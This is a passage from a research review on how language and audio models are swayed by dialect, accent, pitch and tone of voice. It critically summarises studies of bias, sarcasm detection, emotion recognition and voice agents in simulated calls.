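This measure is unfair to an adviser who nearly always gives the same answer, and these models almost never recommended managing at home. Suppose a model recommends it for 2% of messages and a student for 40%, and neither ever changes an answer when a message is reworded. Both are perfectly stable, but the model scores 0.14 bits and the student 0.97. The comparison was also biased against the students, because no student saw two versions of the same case and ordinary disagreement between students therefore counted as instability. People may plausibly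 be steadier than models, but this measure doesn't establish that.

### Dialect in text

Dialect is harder for users to control than politeness. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) adapted a sociolinguistic method in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. They showed language models short texts in African American English or Standard American English and asked for predictions about the people who had produced them, including predictions related to employment and criminal justice. In one version, the two texts had the same meaning, so only the dialect differed.

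The models judged speakers of African American English more negatively. But the same models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt mentioned race openly, according to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). The contrast was greatest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. That training may have taught the models to avoid open prejudice about race without changing how they responded to dialect.

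Later studies found similar bias in newer models and in another language. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports significant bias in nearly all the models tested, both in the traits they associated with dialect speakers and in decisions about them. Mentioning the dialect openly made the models more likely to associate its speakers with being uneducated, the reverse of the American pattern. Developers have put much more effort into preventing racist statements than prejudice against regional speech, which may explain the difference. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated tweets on 12 traits. The tweets were paired so that each pair had the same intent, with one tweet in each of the two American dialects, and the bias was greater when a model saw both together.

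In these experiments, the model's task is to judge the writer. Dialect influenced those judgements, which matters if an employer uses a model to screen applicants. But the experiments don't show that someone who asks for a recipe in dialect will get a worse one.

### Pitch and pauses in sarcasm detection

People word requests differently when they speak than when they write. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) compared written questions with transcripts of how a person would ask them aloud. The models were less accurate on casual speech, with its hesitations and loose structure. Tidying the transcript with a language model recovered only 25 to 50% of the loss, and almost none of it on mathematics problems. A shorter version that also reordered the question produced lower accuracy than the raw transcript for every model. A cascaded system can therefore respond to how a person speaks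 even though its language model receives only the transcript.

Audio-native models also receive the speaker's voice. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined how two of them use it when deciding whether a speaker is being sarcastic. The models were Qwen2.5-Omni and the larger Qwen3-Omni, both open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The test used 1,202 clips from English-language sitcoms and 2,705 from Mandarin stand-up comedy, and about half in each language were sarcastic. Chen and colleagues removed background noise and studio laughter with software, then tested both models in five conditions.

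| Condition | Transcript | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Yes | None |
| Speech only | No | Full voice |
| Prosody only | No | Filtered voice |
| Transcript and speech | Yes | Full voice |
| Transcript and prosody | Yes | Filtered voice |

The filter removed all sound above 300 Hz, which left the melody, loudness and rhythm of speech but made the words unrecognisable. To check this, the researchers ran a speech recogniser on the English clips. It got 9% of characters wrong before filtering and 91% afterwards.

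Adding the full voice to the transcript mostly lowered Qwen3-Omni's threshold for calling a clip sarcastic. In English, false positives (sincere remarks that the model labelled sarcastic) rose by 9.8% of all clips. Only half the clips were sincere, so this increase amounts to nearly one in five sincere remarks. Missed sarcasm fell by 7.5% of all clips, so total errors rose slightly. In Mandarin, false positives rose by 8.6% and missed sarcasm fell by 9.7%, so total errors fell slightly. Qwen3-Omni therefore detected more sarcasm in both languages, although the paper's abstract states that audio added false positives without improving the detection of real sarcasm. Qwen2.5-Omni changed in the same direction in Mandarin and hardly at all in English.

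Given only the filtered voice, Qwen3-Omni called almost nothing sarcastic. But adding the same voice to a transcript raised false positives in English by a number equal to 12.0% of all clips. The transcript seems to let the model find a contradiction between the words and the voice. In one example, a character sincerely exclaims, "You had no relationship!!" The model's written reasoning described the delivery as playful exaggeration that contradicted the serious words, and concluded that the remark was sarcastic.

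To find out which sounds misled the models, Chen and colleagues measured 66 acoustic features of the clips. They first compared real sarcasm with sincere speech. They then compared two groups of sincere clips. The models had judged the first group correctly from text alone but called those clips sarcastic once they had audio, and had judged the second group correctly with audio. The numbers in the table are differences between group averages, in standard deviations.

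| Language | Real sarcasm, compared with sincere speech | False positives, compared with correctly judged sincere speech |
|---|---|---|
| English | Louder peaks (0.47), lower median pitch (−0.40), longer duration (0.32) | Higher maximum pitch (0.27), wider pitch range (0.26), more frequent pauses (0.22) |
| Mandarin | More total pausing (0.80), longer duration (0.76), more rises and falls in pitch (0.74) | Higher average pitch (0.38), less even pauses (0.36), a longer longest pause (0.36) |

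In English, the models' errors were associated with higher pitch, although the sarcastic speakers in these clips lowered their pitch. In Mandarin, both the errors and the real sarcasm were associated with pitch and pausing, but with different aspects of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models respond to a stereotype of expressive speech, with raised pitch and irregular pauses, that doesn't match how sarcastic speakers sound in either set of recordings.

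The comparison alone is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially in English. Only four of the 66 features distinguished the English false positives from the correctly judged clips, and about three would pass a 5% threshold by chance. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the idea directly. They took other sincere clips that the models had judged correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the existing pauses, by about half in English. They kept the words the same and the changes within the range of the naturally occurring false positives.

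After the edit, the models called 34% to 61% of the English clips sarcastic and 19% to 41% of the Mandarin ones, depending on the model and condition. The highest rate came from Qwen3-Omni with a transcript and a filtered voice, a combination that no ordinary user would produce. Its rate was lower with the full voice, perhaps because the rest of the voice made the altered pitch sound less like mockery. The reverse edit, which moved the pitch and pauses of false positives back toward those of correctly judged clips, corrected 30% to 56% of the errors.

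These rates probably overstate the effect of pitch and pauses. The first test used only clips that the models had judged correctly, so the false positive rate started at zero. Some of those clips must have been borderline cases where almost any edit could change the judgement. The reverse test has the same problem, since it started with clips the models got wrong. Lowering the pitch of the correctly judged clips by 8.8% would show how many judgements change after an edit that should not suggest sarcasm.

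It is also unclear how the altered clips sound to people, because no listeners judged them. Software measurements showed that the words remained intelligible and that audio quality fell somewhat. Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which changes to pitch and duration made people more likely to hear sarcasm. If people would also hear the altered clips as sarcastic, the models' answers would be reasonable, even though they count as errors under the original labels.

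The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google model. Adding the full voice to the transcript raised its false positives by 13.2 points in English and 4.6 in Mandarin. The edit designed for the Qwen models changed between 5% and 17% of Gemini's correct judgements, far fewer than for Qwen. Gemini's false positives had a partly different profile, with louder and more variable speech in Mandarin. An edit based on that profile worked better in English, changing 21 points more of the judgements when the model had only the speech. Models from both companies therefore overreact to expressive delivery, but they only partly share the details of the stereotype.

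Using tone to detect sarcasm is legitimate, so the fault in these models is how they interpret the voice. But in most requests, the speaker's accent and identity should not affect the answer.

### Accent and the speaker's voice

Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, used voice cloning to produce the same 40 questions in six English accents, with and without hesitations. Three audio-native models gave 2,880 replies. A language model rated each reply from its text, without information about the voice that had prompted it, and the ratings showed no significant effect of accent on helpfulness.

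Human raters were more sensitive. Eighteen people read sets of four replies and picked the most and least helpful in each. They rated replies to Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly below replies to American ones. The worse replies tended to be short and generic, but were rarely rude. Replies to Indian English speakers were rated highest, so the models were not less helpful to everyone who sounded foreign.

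Mishearing could explain the result for LFM2-Audio, which transcribed the questions badly. The other two models transcribed every accent about equally well. A more serious limitation is that each accent had only one male and one female voice. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues acknowledge that something other than accent in the Eastern European speakers' voices, or a flaw in the cloning, could have caused the difference.

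*Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of voices. The researchers played eight models 1,370 clips in which men and women said the same things, and asked which of two terms better described the speaker, such as "logical" or "emotional", or "lawyer" or "legal assistant". For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the odds of choosing the stereotypically male occupation were 1.9 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's. When the model read the words with a typical male or female name attached, the ratio was 1.3. Models that were poor at recognising a speaker's gender showed little bias.

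Holtermann and colleagues also lowered the highest voices until their average pitch matched that of the lowest ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro then chose the stereotypically female adjective for 47.1% of the altered voices and 46.6% of the naturally low ones, so the gap almost disappeared. This is good evidence that pitch drives the bias. But the test forces a model to describe a stranger when the words provide almost no basis for a description, and users making ordinary requests don't ask for that.

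*VIBE* (2026) used more open-ended tasks to compare 12 models' answers to speakers with different accents. On its scale, zero means that accent made no difference. On one of the five tasks, DeSTA scored 27.4, while the other 11 models scored between 3.0 and 13.5, and several of those differences were not statistically significant.

Results for the same model can also conflict between tests of voice bias. In *VoiceBBQ* (2025), a test of social bias, LLaMA-Omni's answers changed significantly with the speaker's accent and gender, while Qwen2-Audio's hardly changed. Yet Holtermann and colleagues found no significant gender bias in LLaMA-Omni.

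Emotional delivery can also affect high-stakes decisions, such as whether a speech model refuses a harmful request. *MedVoiceBias* (2025) presented 170 clinical cases in 36 synthetic voices and found that models recommended surgery at quite different rates than they did for the same cases in text. Emotional voices increased the difference, and having the models reason explicitly reduced it but did not eliminate it. Some of the difference may come from the switch from text to audio, which can affect a model's answers whoever is speaking. The added effect of emotion is better evidence that the voice itself mattered, because the delivery changed while the medical content stayed the same.

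## The case that speech systems follow the words and ignore the voice

Most studies in which the words and the voice conflict find that the words largely determine a model's answer and the voice adds little, a pattern researchers call lexical dominance. In the sarcasm experiments, however, a change of pitch was enough to alter a model's answer.

Researchers usually test whether a speech system follows the words and ignores the voice by using incongruent items, utterances whose words and delivery point to different answers. For example, a speaker says "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!" in a sad voice, and the model has to name the emotion in the voice. If it answers "happy", it probably followed the words. The same sentence in a happy voice wouldn't show which cue the model used, because both point to "happy".

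### Naming the emotion in a voice

Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, used GPT-4.5 to write 104 sentences with happy, sad, angry or neutral content. Some of the emotional sentences name the emotion, while others only imply it, such as "I can't stop smiling after our date last night." The researchers then used three speech synthesisers to voice every sentence in happy, sad, angry and neutral tones. The resulting dataset, EMIS, has 1,248 clips, and the tone matches the content in a quarter of them. They prompted four open models to name the emotion in each clip using only the tone of voice and ignoring the meaning of the words.

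The researchers scored each answer twice, once against the emotion in the voice and once against the emotion in the words. A model that always follows the words scores 100% on words and 25% on voice, because the two agree in a quarter of the clips. A model that guesses scores about 25% on both. The table shows percentages averaged over the three synthesisers. The last row shows results for a conventional emotion recogniser that uses only the sound.

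| System | Emotion named: voice | Emotion named: words | Emotion implied: voice | Emotion implied: words | Neutral sentence: voice | Neutral sentence: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 26.0 | 98.2 | 29.6 | 72.6 | 25.0 | 9.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 26.7 | 97.4 | 33.1 | 76.9 | 39.1 | 82.0 |
| DeSTA2 | 25.6 | 96.1 | 27.8 | 90.1 | 34.3 | 8.9 |
| SALMONN | 27.7 | 83.6 | 28.4 | 25.0 | 29.8 | 84.3 |
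| Acoustic recogniser | 50.2 | 29.9 | 48.9 | 32.4 | 48.7 | 6.2 |

When the sentence named an emotion, all four models followed the words almost entirely, even though they were told to ignore them. When the emotion was only implied, SALMONN stopped following the words but was hardly better at identifying the emotion in the voice. Audio Flamingo 3 made some use of the voice when the words were neutral. It called 82% of those clips neutral, but it could only have scored 39.1% on the voice if most of its other answers were right.

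Corrêa and colleagues also measured how strongly the models' answers were associated with each cue, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The value was 0.65 for the emotion in the words and 0.08 for the emotion in the voice.

A missed emotion counts against a model only if the synthesiser produced that emotion. Forty people identified the intended emotion in 62.0% of the clips from one synthesiser, 58.1% from another and 39.4% from the third, compared with 70.8% for real recordings. The weak third synthesiser does not explain the result, because even on the clips that people recognised best, no model scored above 26.9% on the voice when the sentence named an emotion. The acoustic recogniser did much better, although it had the advantage of training on the database that supplied the synthesisers' reference voices.

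*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026, presents a benchmark called LISTEN. The benchmark draws on existing recordings of actors, television programmes, podcasts and online videos. It has four conditions: neutral words in an emotional voice, words and voice that agree, words and voice that conflict (mostly sarcasm), and sounds without words, such as laughter and sighs. The researchers tested six models, one of which reads only text. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the other five when given only the audio.

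| Model | Neutral words | Words and voice agree | Words and voice conflict | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.6 | 36.9 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 30.7 | 35.8 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3 | 42.4 | 37.4 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0 | 36.6 | 38.5 | 22.7 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 22.7 |
| *Guessing at random* | 12.5 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
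| *Always giving the most common answer* | 16.9 | 26.5 | 39.0 | 32.6 |

When words and voice conflicted, every model did worse than a program that always gives the same answer, but this doesn't show that the models followed the words. Given only the transcripts of the sarcastic clips, Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly answered happiness, neutral, surprise or sadness. Given the audio, it often answered ridicule or frustration, and the other models behaved similarly. The models therefore seem to have used the voice to detect that something was wrong, although they could not identify the emotion.

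The scores on the wordless clips, which were among the lowest, support the same reading. A model that could recognise vocal emotion but gave more weight to words should do better when there are no words. LISTEN is good evidence that the models were bad at recognising vocal emotion and answered "neutral" too often, but it is weaker evidence than EMIS that the words overrode the voice.

Some of LISTEN's labels are also unreliable. *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) points out that the transcript "Somebody please call 911" is labelled "happiness" because the label came from the original recording, not the words. In the same paper, a text model judged 651 transcripts and agreed with LISTEN's labels on 36.9%. This makes the benchmark's text-only scores hard to interpret but affects the audio scores in the table much less.

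In EMIS and LISTEN, a model must give a single emotion, so one that detects both cues can report only one of them. Chen, Ho and colleagues removed this problem by asking for both the emotion in the voice and whether the words were positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, CREMA-ASIS, combines sentences from Reddit with synthetic voices modelled on actors. The table shows the percentage of clips of each kind for which each model got both answers right.

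| Voice | Words | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | GPT-audio-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | Negative | 88 | 74 | 88 | 51 |
| Angry | Positive | 2 | 27 | 44 | 0 |
| Happy | Positive | 16 | 10 | 70 | 52 |
| Happy | Negative | 0 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| Sad | Negative | 17 | 30 | 16 | 12 |
| Sad | Positive | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Anger gives the clearest comparison, because the models usually recognised it when the words were negative. Qwen2-Audio's score for angry speech fell from 88% with negative words to 2% with positive words, although it only had to report an angry voice and positive words. GPT-audio-mini's results are partly due to technical failures, because it could not process 928 of the 5,879 test clips and the researchers counted those as wrong.

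### Background sounds and speaker identity

The transcript also omits where the speaker is and, usually, who is speaking. *DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on emotion, background sound and speaker identity with 2,756 clips, including the emotion clips from EMIS. In the background-sound clips, a voice might talk about a kitchen over the noise of traffic. In the speaker-identity clips, a young man's voice might read a sentence about being a retired grandmother. The models answered in their own words, and another language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged whether each answer matched the sound, the misleading text or neither.

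The researchers tested the conflicting clips with and without a written prompt that supported the wrong answer. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Model | Emotion | Emotion, misleading prompt | Background | Background, misleading prompt | Speaker | Speaker, misleading prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 54.7 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.7 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 37.9 | 23.7 |
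| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 14.6 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 2.3 | 66.4 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 8.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 32.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 6.0 | 0.1 | 14.3 | 7.9 | 71.1 | 32.8 |
| SALMONN | 9.8 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 72.8 | 27.6 |

Guessing among the four emotions would give 25%, so the emotion scores are well below chance. A system that follows the words would score below chance here, because the table excludes clips in which the words and voice agree. For background sound, guessing among the 18 environments would give 5.6%. The speaker questions have no single chance level, because some are about gender, some about age and some about both.

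Four people judged 100 of the conflicting clips of each kind. They identified the emotion correctly 51.7% of the time, the background 75.0% and the speaker 100%. They chose from a list while the models gave open answers, which probably helped the people, but this cannot explain a gap between 75% and 4%.

Speaker identity is a partial exception to lexical dominance. Three models got about two-thirds or more of the speaker-identity clips right but scored below 15% on emotion. It is usually easier to hear whether a speaker is a man or a woman than whether they are sad, so models seem to do better when the vocal cue is more obvious.

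The written prompt also affects the answers. Xiong and colleagues tested clips in which words and voice agreed and only the prompt was wrong, and accuracy on emotion fell between 1.3% and 25.9%. The spoken words supported the right answer, so the errors show reliance on the prompt rather than a preference for words over voice. GPT-4o-Audio, the extreme case, named the right emotion 93.6% of the time when the prompt stated it and repeated the wrong emotion 94.8% of the time when the prompt stated that. Without a prompt, 64.7% of its answers about conflicting clips matched the words, and 34.3% were vague, refusals or otherwise wrong. Its answers about speaker identity are not broken down this way, so refusals may explain its score of 0.9% there.

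Xiong and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the sound but don't rely on it. Their evidence is a sensitivity score, the share of items on which the judge's verdict changes between a matching clip and a conflicting one. That score can't support the conclusion. A model that works only from the words is right about the matching clip and wrong about the conflicting one, so the verdict changes even if its two answers are identical. Such a model could score 100% without perceiving anything but the words. GPT-4o-Audio scored 94.0% for sensitivity on the conflicting emotion clips, with an accuracy of 0.4%.

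### How people weigh words and voice

The listeners in these studies were told to judge the voice. Other experiments have asked people what a sentence conveys as a whole, which is closer to ordinary conversation. Ben-David, Gal-Rosenblum and colleagues (2019), in *Age-Related Differences in the Perception of Emotion in Spoken Language*, played Hebrew sentences to 40 younger adults (average age 25) and 40 older adults (average age 70). An actress had recorded the sentences in every combination of five emotional tones and five kinds of content. The listeners rated from 1 to 6 how strongly each sentence expressed a given emotion.

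| Where the emotion appeared | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the voice | 4.25 | 3.39 |
| Only in the words | 2.87 | 3.61 |

Younger adults gave more weight to the voice than to the words, as did the 80 young adults in the original 2016 version of the test. Older adults weighted the two about equally, with a slight preference for the words. *More Than Words* (Taitelbaum-Swead et al., 2022) reports that several studies using this test, with over 180 young listeners in total, consistently found a bias toward the voice.

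People do not fully ignore the words either. When Ben-David and colleagues told listeners to rate only one cue, an emotion in the other cue still raised their ratings on a six-point scale, by about 0.26 points among younger adults and 0.43 among older ones. Expecting a machine to separate the two cues perfectly is therefore too strict. But these effects were small, whereas the models in EMIS reported the emotion in the words almost every time the sentence named one.

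The human preference for the voice isn't universal. Carbone, Filippi and Petrone (2025), in *The Interplay Between Emotional Semantics and Prosody*, found that tone conveyed anger and happiness to 77 French listeners more effectively than words did. They also cite studies in which American listeners paid more attention to the words and Japanese listeners to the tone. *Semantics Outperforms Prosody in Emotional Speech Processing* (2024) describes similar disagreement and notes that it may come from experimental design as well as culture. For instance, actors' exaggerated voices may inflate the weight of tone. Still, even the older adults in Ben-David's study, who relied on the voice least, gave it nearly as much weight as the words.

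### A crying caller, a frightened customer and a sarcastic volunteer

Labelling an emotion is an artificial task, and a system that does it badly might still respond sensibly to an upset caller. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (June 2026), Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou therefore tested the decisions of four commercial systems that take in speech and reply in speech. Two come from Alibaba: Qwen3.5 Omni Plus and the faster Qwen3.5 Omni Flash. The other two are GPT Realtime 2, from OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, from Google.

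Each system acted as the agent in three telephone calls:

- A 911 dispatcher calls back a number that has just disconnected. The caller says it was an accident and that everything is fine, either calmly or while crying. The expected response to the crying caller is to send someone to check on them.
- A bank's fraud department asks a customer to confirm a transfer of $8,400. The customer authorises it in a calm or a frightened voice. Fear may mean that someone is forcing the customer to pay, so the expected response is to pass the case to other staff.
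- A community centre recruits volunteers for a food drive. The person agrees with real enthusiasm or with mocking sarcasm, and the agent should not enrol the sarcastic one.

Both versions of a call opened with the same words. GPT-5.5 then wrote the rest of the caller's lines without stating the emotion, and a synthesiser spoke them in the same manner as the opening. Each system handled each version five times.

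| Call | Outcome when the voice signalled a problem | Outcome in the control version |
|---|---|---|
| 911 callback | Call ended in 20 of 20 runs | Call ended in 20 of 20 |
| Bank transfer | Transfer approved in 19 of 20 | Transfer approved in 20 of 20 |
| Volunteer recruitment | Caller enrolled in 20 of 20 | Caller enrolled in 20 of 20 |

Bartelds and colleagues report that decisions matched the words in 119 of 120 runs. Half of the runs were control calls in which the words and the voice led to the same decision, so they can't show which one a system followed. In the 60 calls where the two conflicted, decisions matched the words in 59, and the one exception came from GPT Realtime 2.

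The researchers also played the opening clips to each system and asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, 20 times per clip. GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus reliably said yes for the emotional clips and less often for the controls. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus made no mistakes. A text model given only the transcripts never said yes about distress or fear, and said yes about sarcasm in five of 20 runs. Qwen3.5 Omni Flash did much worse. It called both the frightened and the calm customer frightened every time, and called the sincere volunteer sarcastic in all 20 runs but the sarcastic one in only four.

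The linguistics blog Language Log summed up the study in the title of a 2026 post, *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*. The title describes the systems' decisions well but goes too far about the systems themselves, because a text model with a synthetic voice could not have told the crying clip from the calm one.

### Accent and age

Bartelds and colleagues found that the systems also followed the words in two other judgements. In one, synthetic speakers with Indian, Australian, Nigerian, French and Mandarin accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, and the systems had to say where each speaker sounded like they were from. GPT Realtime 2 named the right accent in at most one of the 15 runs for each speaker, and Qwen3.5 Omni Flash never did. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was right seven times for the Indian speaker and no more than twice for any other. The systems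 mostly named the country in the passage. GPT Realtime 2, for example, called an Australian voice Italian and cited features of pronunciation that were not in the recording. Five human listeners chose the right accent from a list in 19 of 25 judgements.

Qwen3.5 Omni Plus did far better with the Indian speaker (13 of 15), the Australian (10) and the French (10), but not with the Nigerian (2) or the Mandarin speaker (0).

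In the age test, adult voices read lines written for a small child, including one about getting a sticker at preschool. The prompt included an instruction to go by the voice if it conflicted with the content. GPT Realtime 2 gave a child's age in all 40 runs, and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus gave an adult's age in only two, despite its success with accents. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which was poor at accents, gave an adult's age in 19. Human listeners' median estimates for the four voices ranged from 40 to 85 years.

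These scripts are unusually misleading. The passage about Italy mentions Tuscan hills, gelato, Ferrari and five Italian cities in one sentence. The test shows that words can override an accent, but not that a system would misjudge the accent of someone talking about a neutral topic such as the weather.

### Instructions to attend to the voice

The systems might have ignored the voice because nobody told them it mattered. Bartelds and colleagues tested this with two additions to the prompt. An "attend" instruction told the agent to pay close attention to how the caller sounded. An "override" instruction added that the agent must not act on the words alone if the tone suggested distress, coercion or insincerity. The table shows how many of five frightened or calm customers each system referred to other staff.

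| System | Attend, frightened | Attend, calm | Override, frightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Plus | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The attend instruction made GPT Realtime 2 more cautious with all callers, not specifically with frightened ones. The override instruction worked much better: the systems escalated 15 of the 20 frightened calls, and each still approved four of its five calm ones. So at least some of the systems can act on a voice when the prompt specifies what the tone should change.

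The same kind of instruction failed almost completely in the other two calls. The systems mentioned the caller's distress more often but still ended 39 of the 40 calls with crying callers. The one exception was a call with Qwen3.5 Omni Plus under the override instruction. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live declined one sarcastic volunteer in five under each instruction, and no other system declined any.

The original prompts may explain some of this. The 911 prompt describes the call as "a short, routine callback", which encourages the agent to finish quickly. But the recruitment prompt already instructed the agent to check whether the caller's agreement matched their willingness, so the result for the sarcastic volunteers is the hardest to attribute to missing instructions.

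The study is small. Every caller's voice was synthetic, and each call had only one opening clip per delivery. Five listeners heard the intended emotion in every emotional clip, but they also heard it in 4 of 15 judgements of the controls. Five runs are too few to estimate how often a given system fails, since a system that referred 40% of frightened customers would still approve five in a row about 8% of the time. The agreement between four systems makes the overall pattern convincing, at least for these three calls, but the differences between systems under each instruction could easily be due to chance.

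### Results from other tests and newer models

Later work mostly supports lexical dominance. *Heard but Not Heeded* (September 2026) asked three models to name the speaker's tone from seven options, so guessing would score 14.3%. Qwen2-Audio scored 19.7% and Chroma 22.6%. Chroma labelled "Go to hell!" angry in all seven speaking styles, including laughing. But Qwen2.5-Omni scored 53.7% and tracked the speaker's style even when the words were neutral. The same model had scored 34.0% on LISTEN's neutral sentences, so the choice of recordings and answer options greatly affects the score.

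Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and GPT Realtime 2, which Bartelds and colleagues also tested, ranked first and a close second in a test of whether an agent notices that a caller's tone changes the meaning of an apparent confirmation. The test is part of *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, published in July 2026. The two systems beat the others, but their ranks don't show that they usually respond correctly. In September, *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* found that 11 of 23 systems acted on something in the audio beyond the words. The 23 included seven commercial real-time agents, only one of which did so.

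The most recent result, from November, shows one of the largest gaps between the effects of words and voice. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) tested eight models with frustrated and neutral versions of both. Although the models were told to ignore the words, changing the words altered the rate of "frustrated" labels by 41 to 75 percentage points, depending on the model, while changing the voice altered it by 0.5 to 3.4 points. However, the frustrated voice was mild, and the models did detect strong acted anger. An obvious vocal cue also had more effect in the results for speaker identity.

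Synthetic conflicts between words and voice might exaggerate how often this matters with real speakers, but the problem is not confined to artificial clips. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far words and voice diverge naturally in three existing collections of speech, and found that greater divergence predicted more errors. These errors are in labelling emotion, though, and no comparable evidence from natural calls covers decisions like ending a call. Bartelds and colleagues also published before OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers, so their results do not apply to that model.

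### Why the words might dominate

One proposed cause is that most audio-native models began as text models. Developers take a language model trained on an enormous amount of text and adapt it to speech with much less audio. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* suggests that such a model may keep its preference for words. The developers of the Qwen Omni models and Baichuan-Omni describe building them this way, but Google has not disclosed how it trained Gemini 2.5.

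The other proposal concerns the audio encoder, which converts sound into vectors for the language model. Training an encoder mainly to recognise words does little to make it preserve a tremble in the voice. VoxParadox, a study cited by Bartelds and colleagues, found that encoders lose much of the vocal detail in their deeper layers and that the language model makes little use of what remains. The two explanations are therefore compatible.

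GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus could all report the caller's emotion when asked, but that information rarely affected their decisions. Loss in the encoder can't fully explain this, because the information reached the part of the system that produces answers.

If training is the main cause, more suitable training should help. Chen, Ho and colleagues trained three models further on CREMA-ASIS, whose 65,534 training clips include many in which the words conflict with the voice. The table shows how this changed the models' accuracy, in percent, at naming the emotion in the voice. The LISTEN figures exclude recordings from sources used in the extra training.

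| Model | CREMA-ASIS, before | CREMA-ASIS, after | LISTEN, before | LISTEN, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 35.6 | 78.3 | 51.5 | 57.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 42.1 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 48.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 42.6 | 75.1 | 60.7 | 62.0 |

The gains on CREMA-ASIS are large, and the models still transcribed speech about as well as before. Their design therefore does not prevent them from using the voice. But the improvement hardly carried over to LISTEN. Kimi-Audio got worse on it, possibly because its original training included some LISTEN recordings and the new training weakened what it had learned from them.

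The trained models may also have learned how one synthesiser renders each emotion, rather than vocal emotion itself. Three people, two of whom co-wrote the study, listened to 150 of the test clips, and their majority vote matched the intended emotion 64.6% of the time. All three models scored at least ten points higher on the full test set. The response rankers trained on human-written traps could take a similar shortcut by learning to reject long replies.

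## Whether tone of voice should change the response

The researchers who tested crying callers and frightened customers assumed that the voice should change the outcome. Others assume that a good answer stays the same whoever asks and however they sound. A system that treats calm and angry callers identically is robust by the second standard, but by the first it wrongly ignores tone of voice.

### Benchmarks that expect the same answer

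Someone who asks for the capital of Peru should hear "Lima" whatever their mood or age. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to voice assistants. The researchers converted 199 written questions to speech and varied the speed, volume, pitch, accent and age of the voice, but not its emotion. GPT-4o mini scored the text of each answer from 1 to 5 against the written question. The score depended only on the quality of the content, so an assistant could not raise it by adapting to the speaker.

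Most of the assistants did about equally well across ages and pitches, but VITA gave worse answers to children and to high-pitched voices. Every assistant did worse with Indian and Philippine accents. These differences are faults, since the speakers asked the same questions and got worse answers.

A cascade built on GPT-4o had the highest overall score on spoken questions, 87.23, ahead of the audio-native GPT-4o-Audio at 86.42. A system can therefore come first on this benchmark without access to tone.

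### Benchmarks that expect the answer to adapt

*SD-Eval* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 7,303 utterances that vary in emotion, accent, age or background sound. A language model receives the transcript of an utterance, a label such as "sad" and the system's reply, and scores the reply from 1 to 10. For emotion, the criteria include whether the reply's sentiment suits the speaker's. For age, they include the reply's tone, and for accent, whether the reply contains "appropriate slang".

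Ao and colleagues left out neutral speech because the right response to it depends mainly on content. They also removed clips in which the words and the voice were both positive or both negative. The emotion test therefore consists of cases chosen to make emotion matter, so a high score doesn't show that a system ignores emotion when it should.

People who rated a sample of the replies preferred the adapted ones. In the accent test, they gave an average of 6.71 to a cascade, 7.95 to a model that received the speech, and 8.30 to a text model that received the transcript and the correct accent label. But all three models were trained on replies written to imitate the speaker's accent, and the cascade had no information about which accent to imitate, so some of its low ratings may reflect its use of the wrong slang. Nobody rated a reply without slang, which is what most assistants would give.

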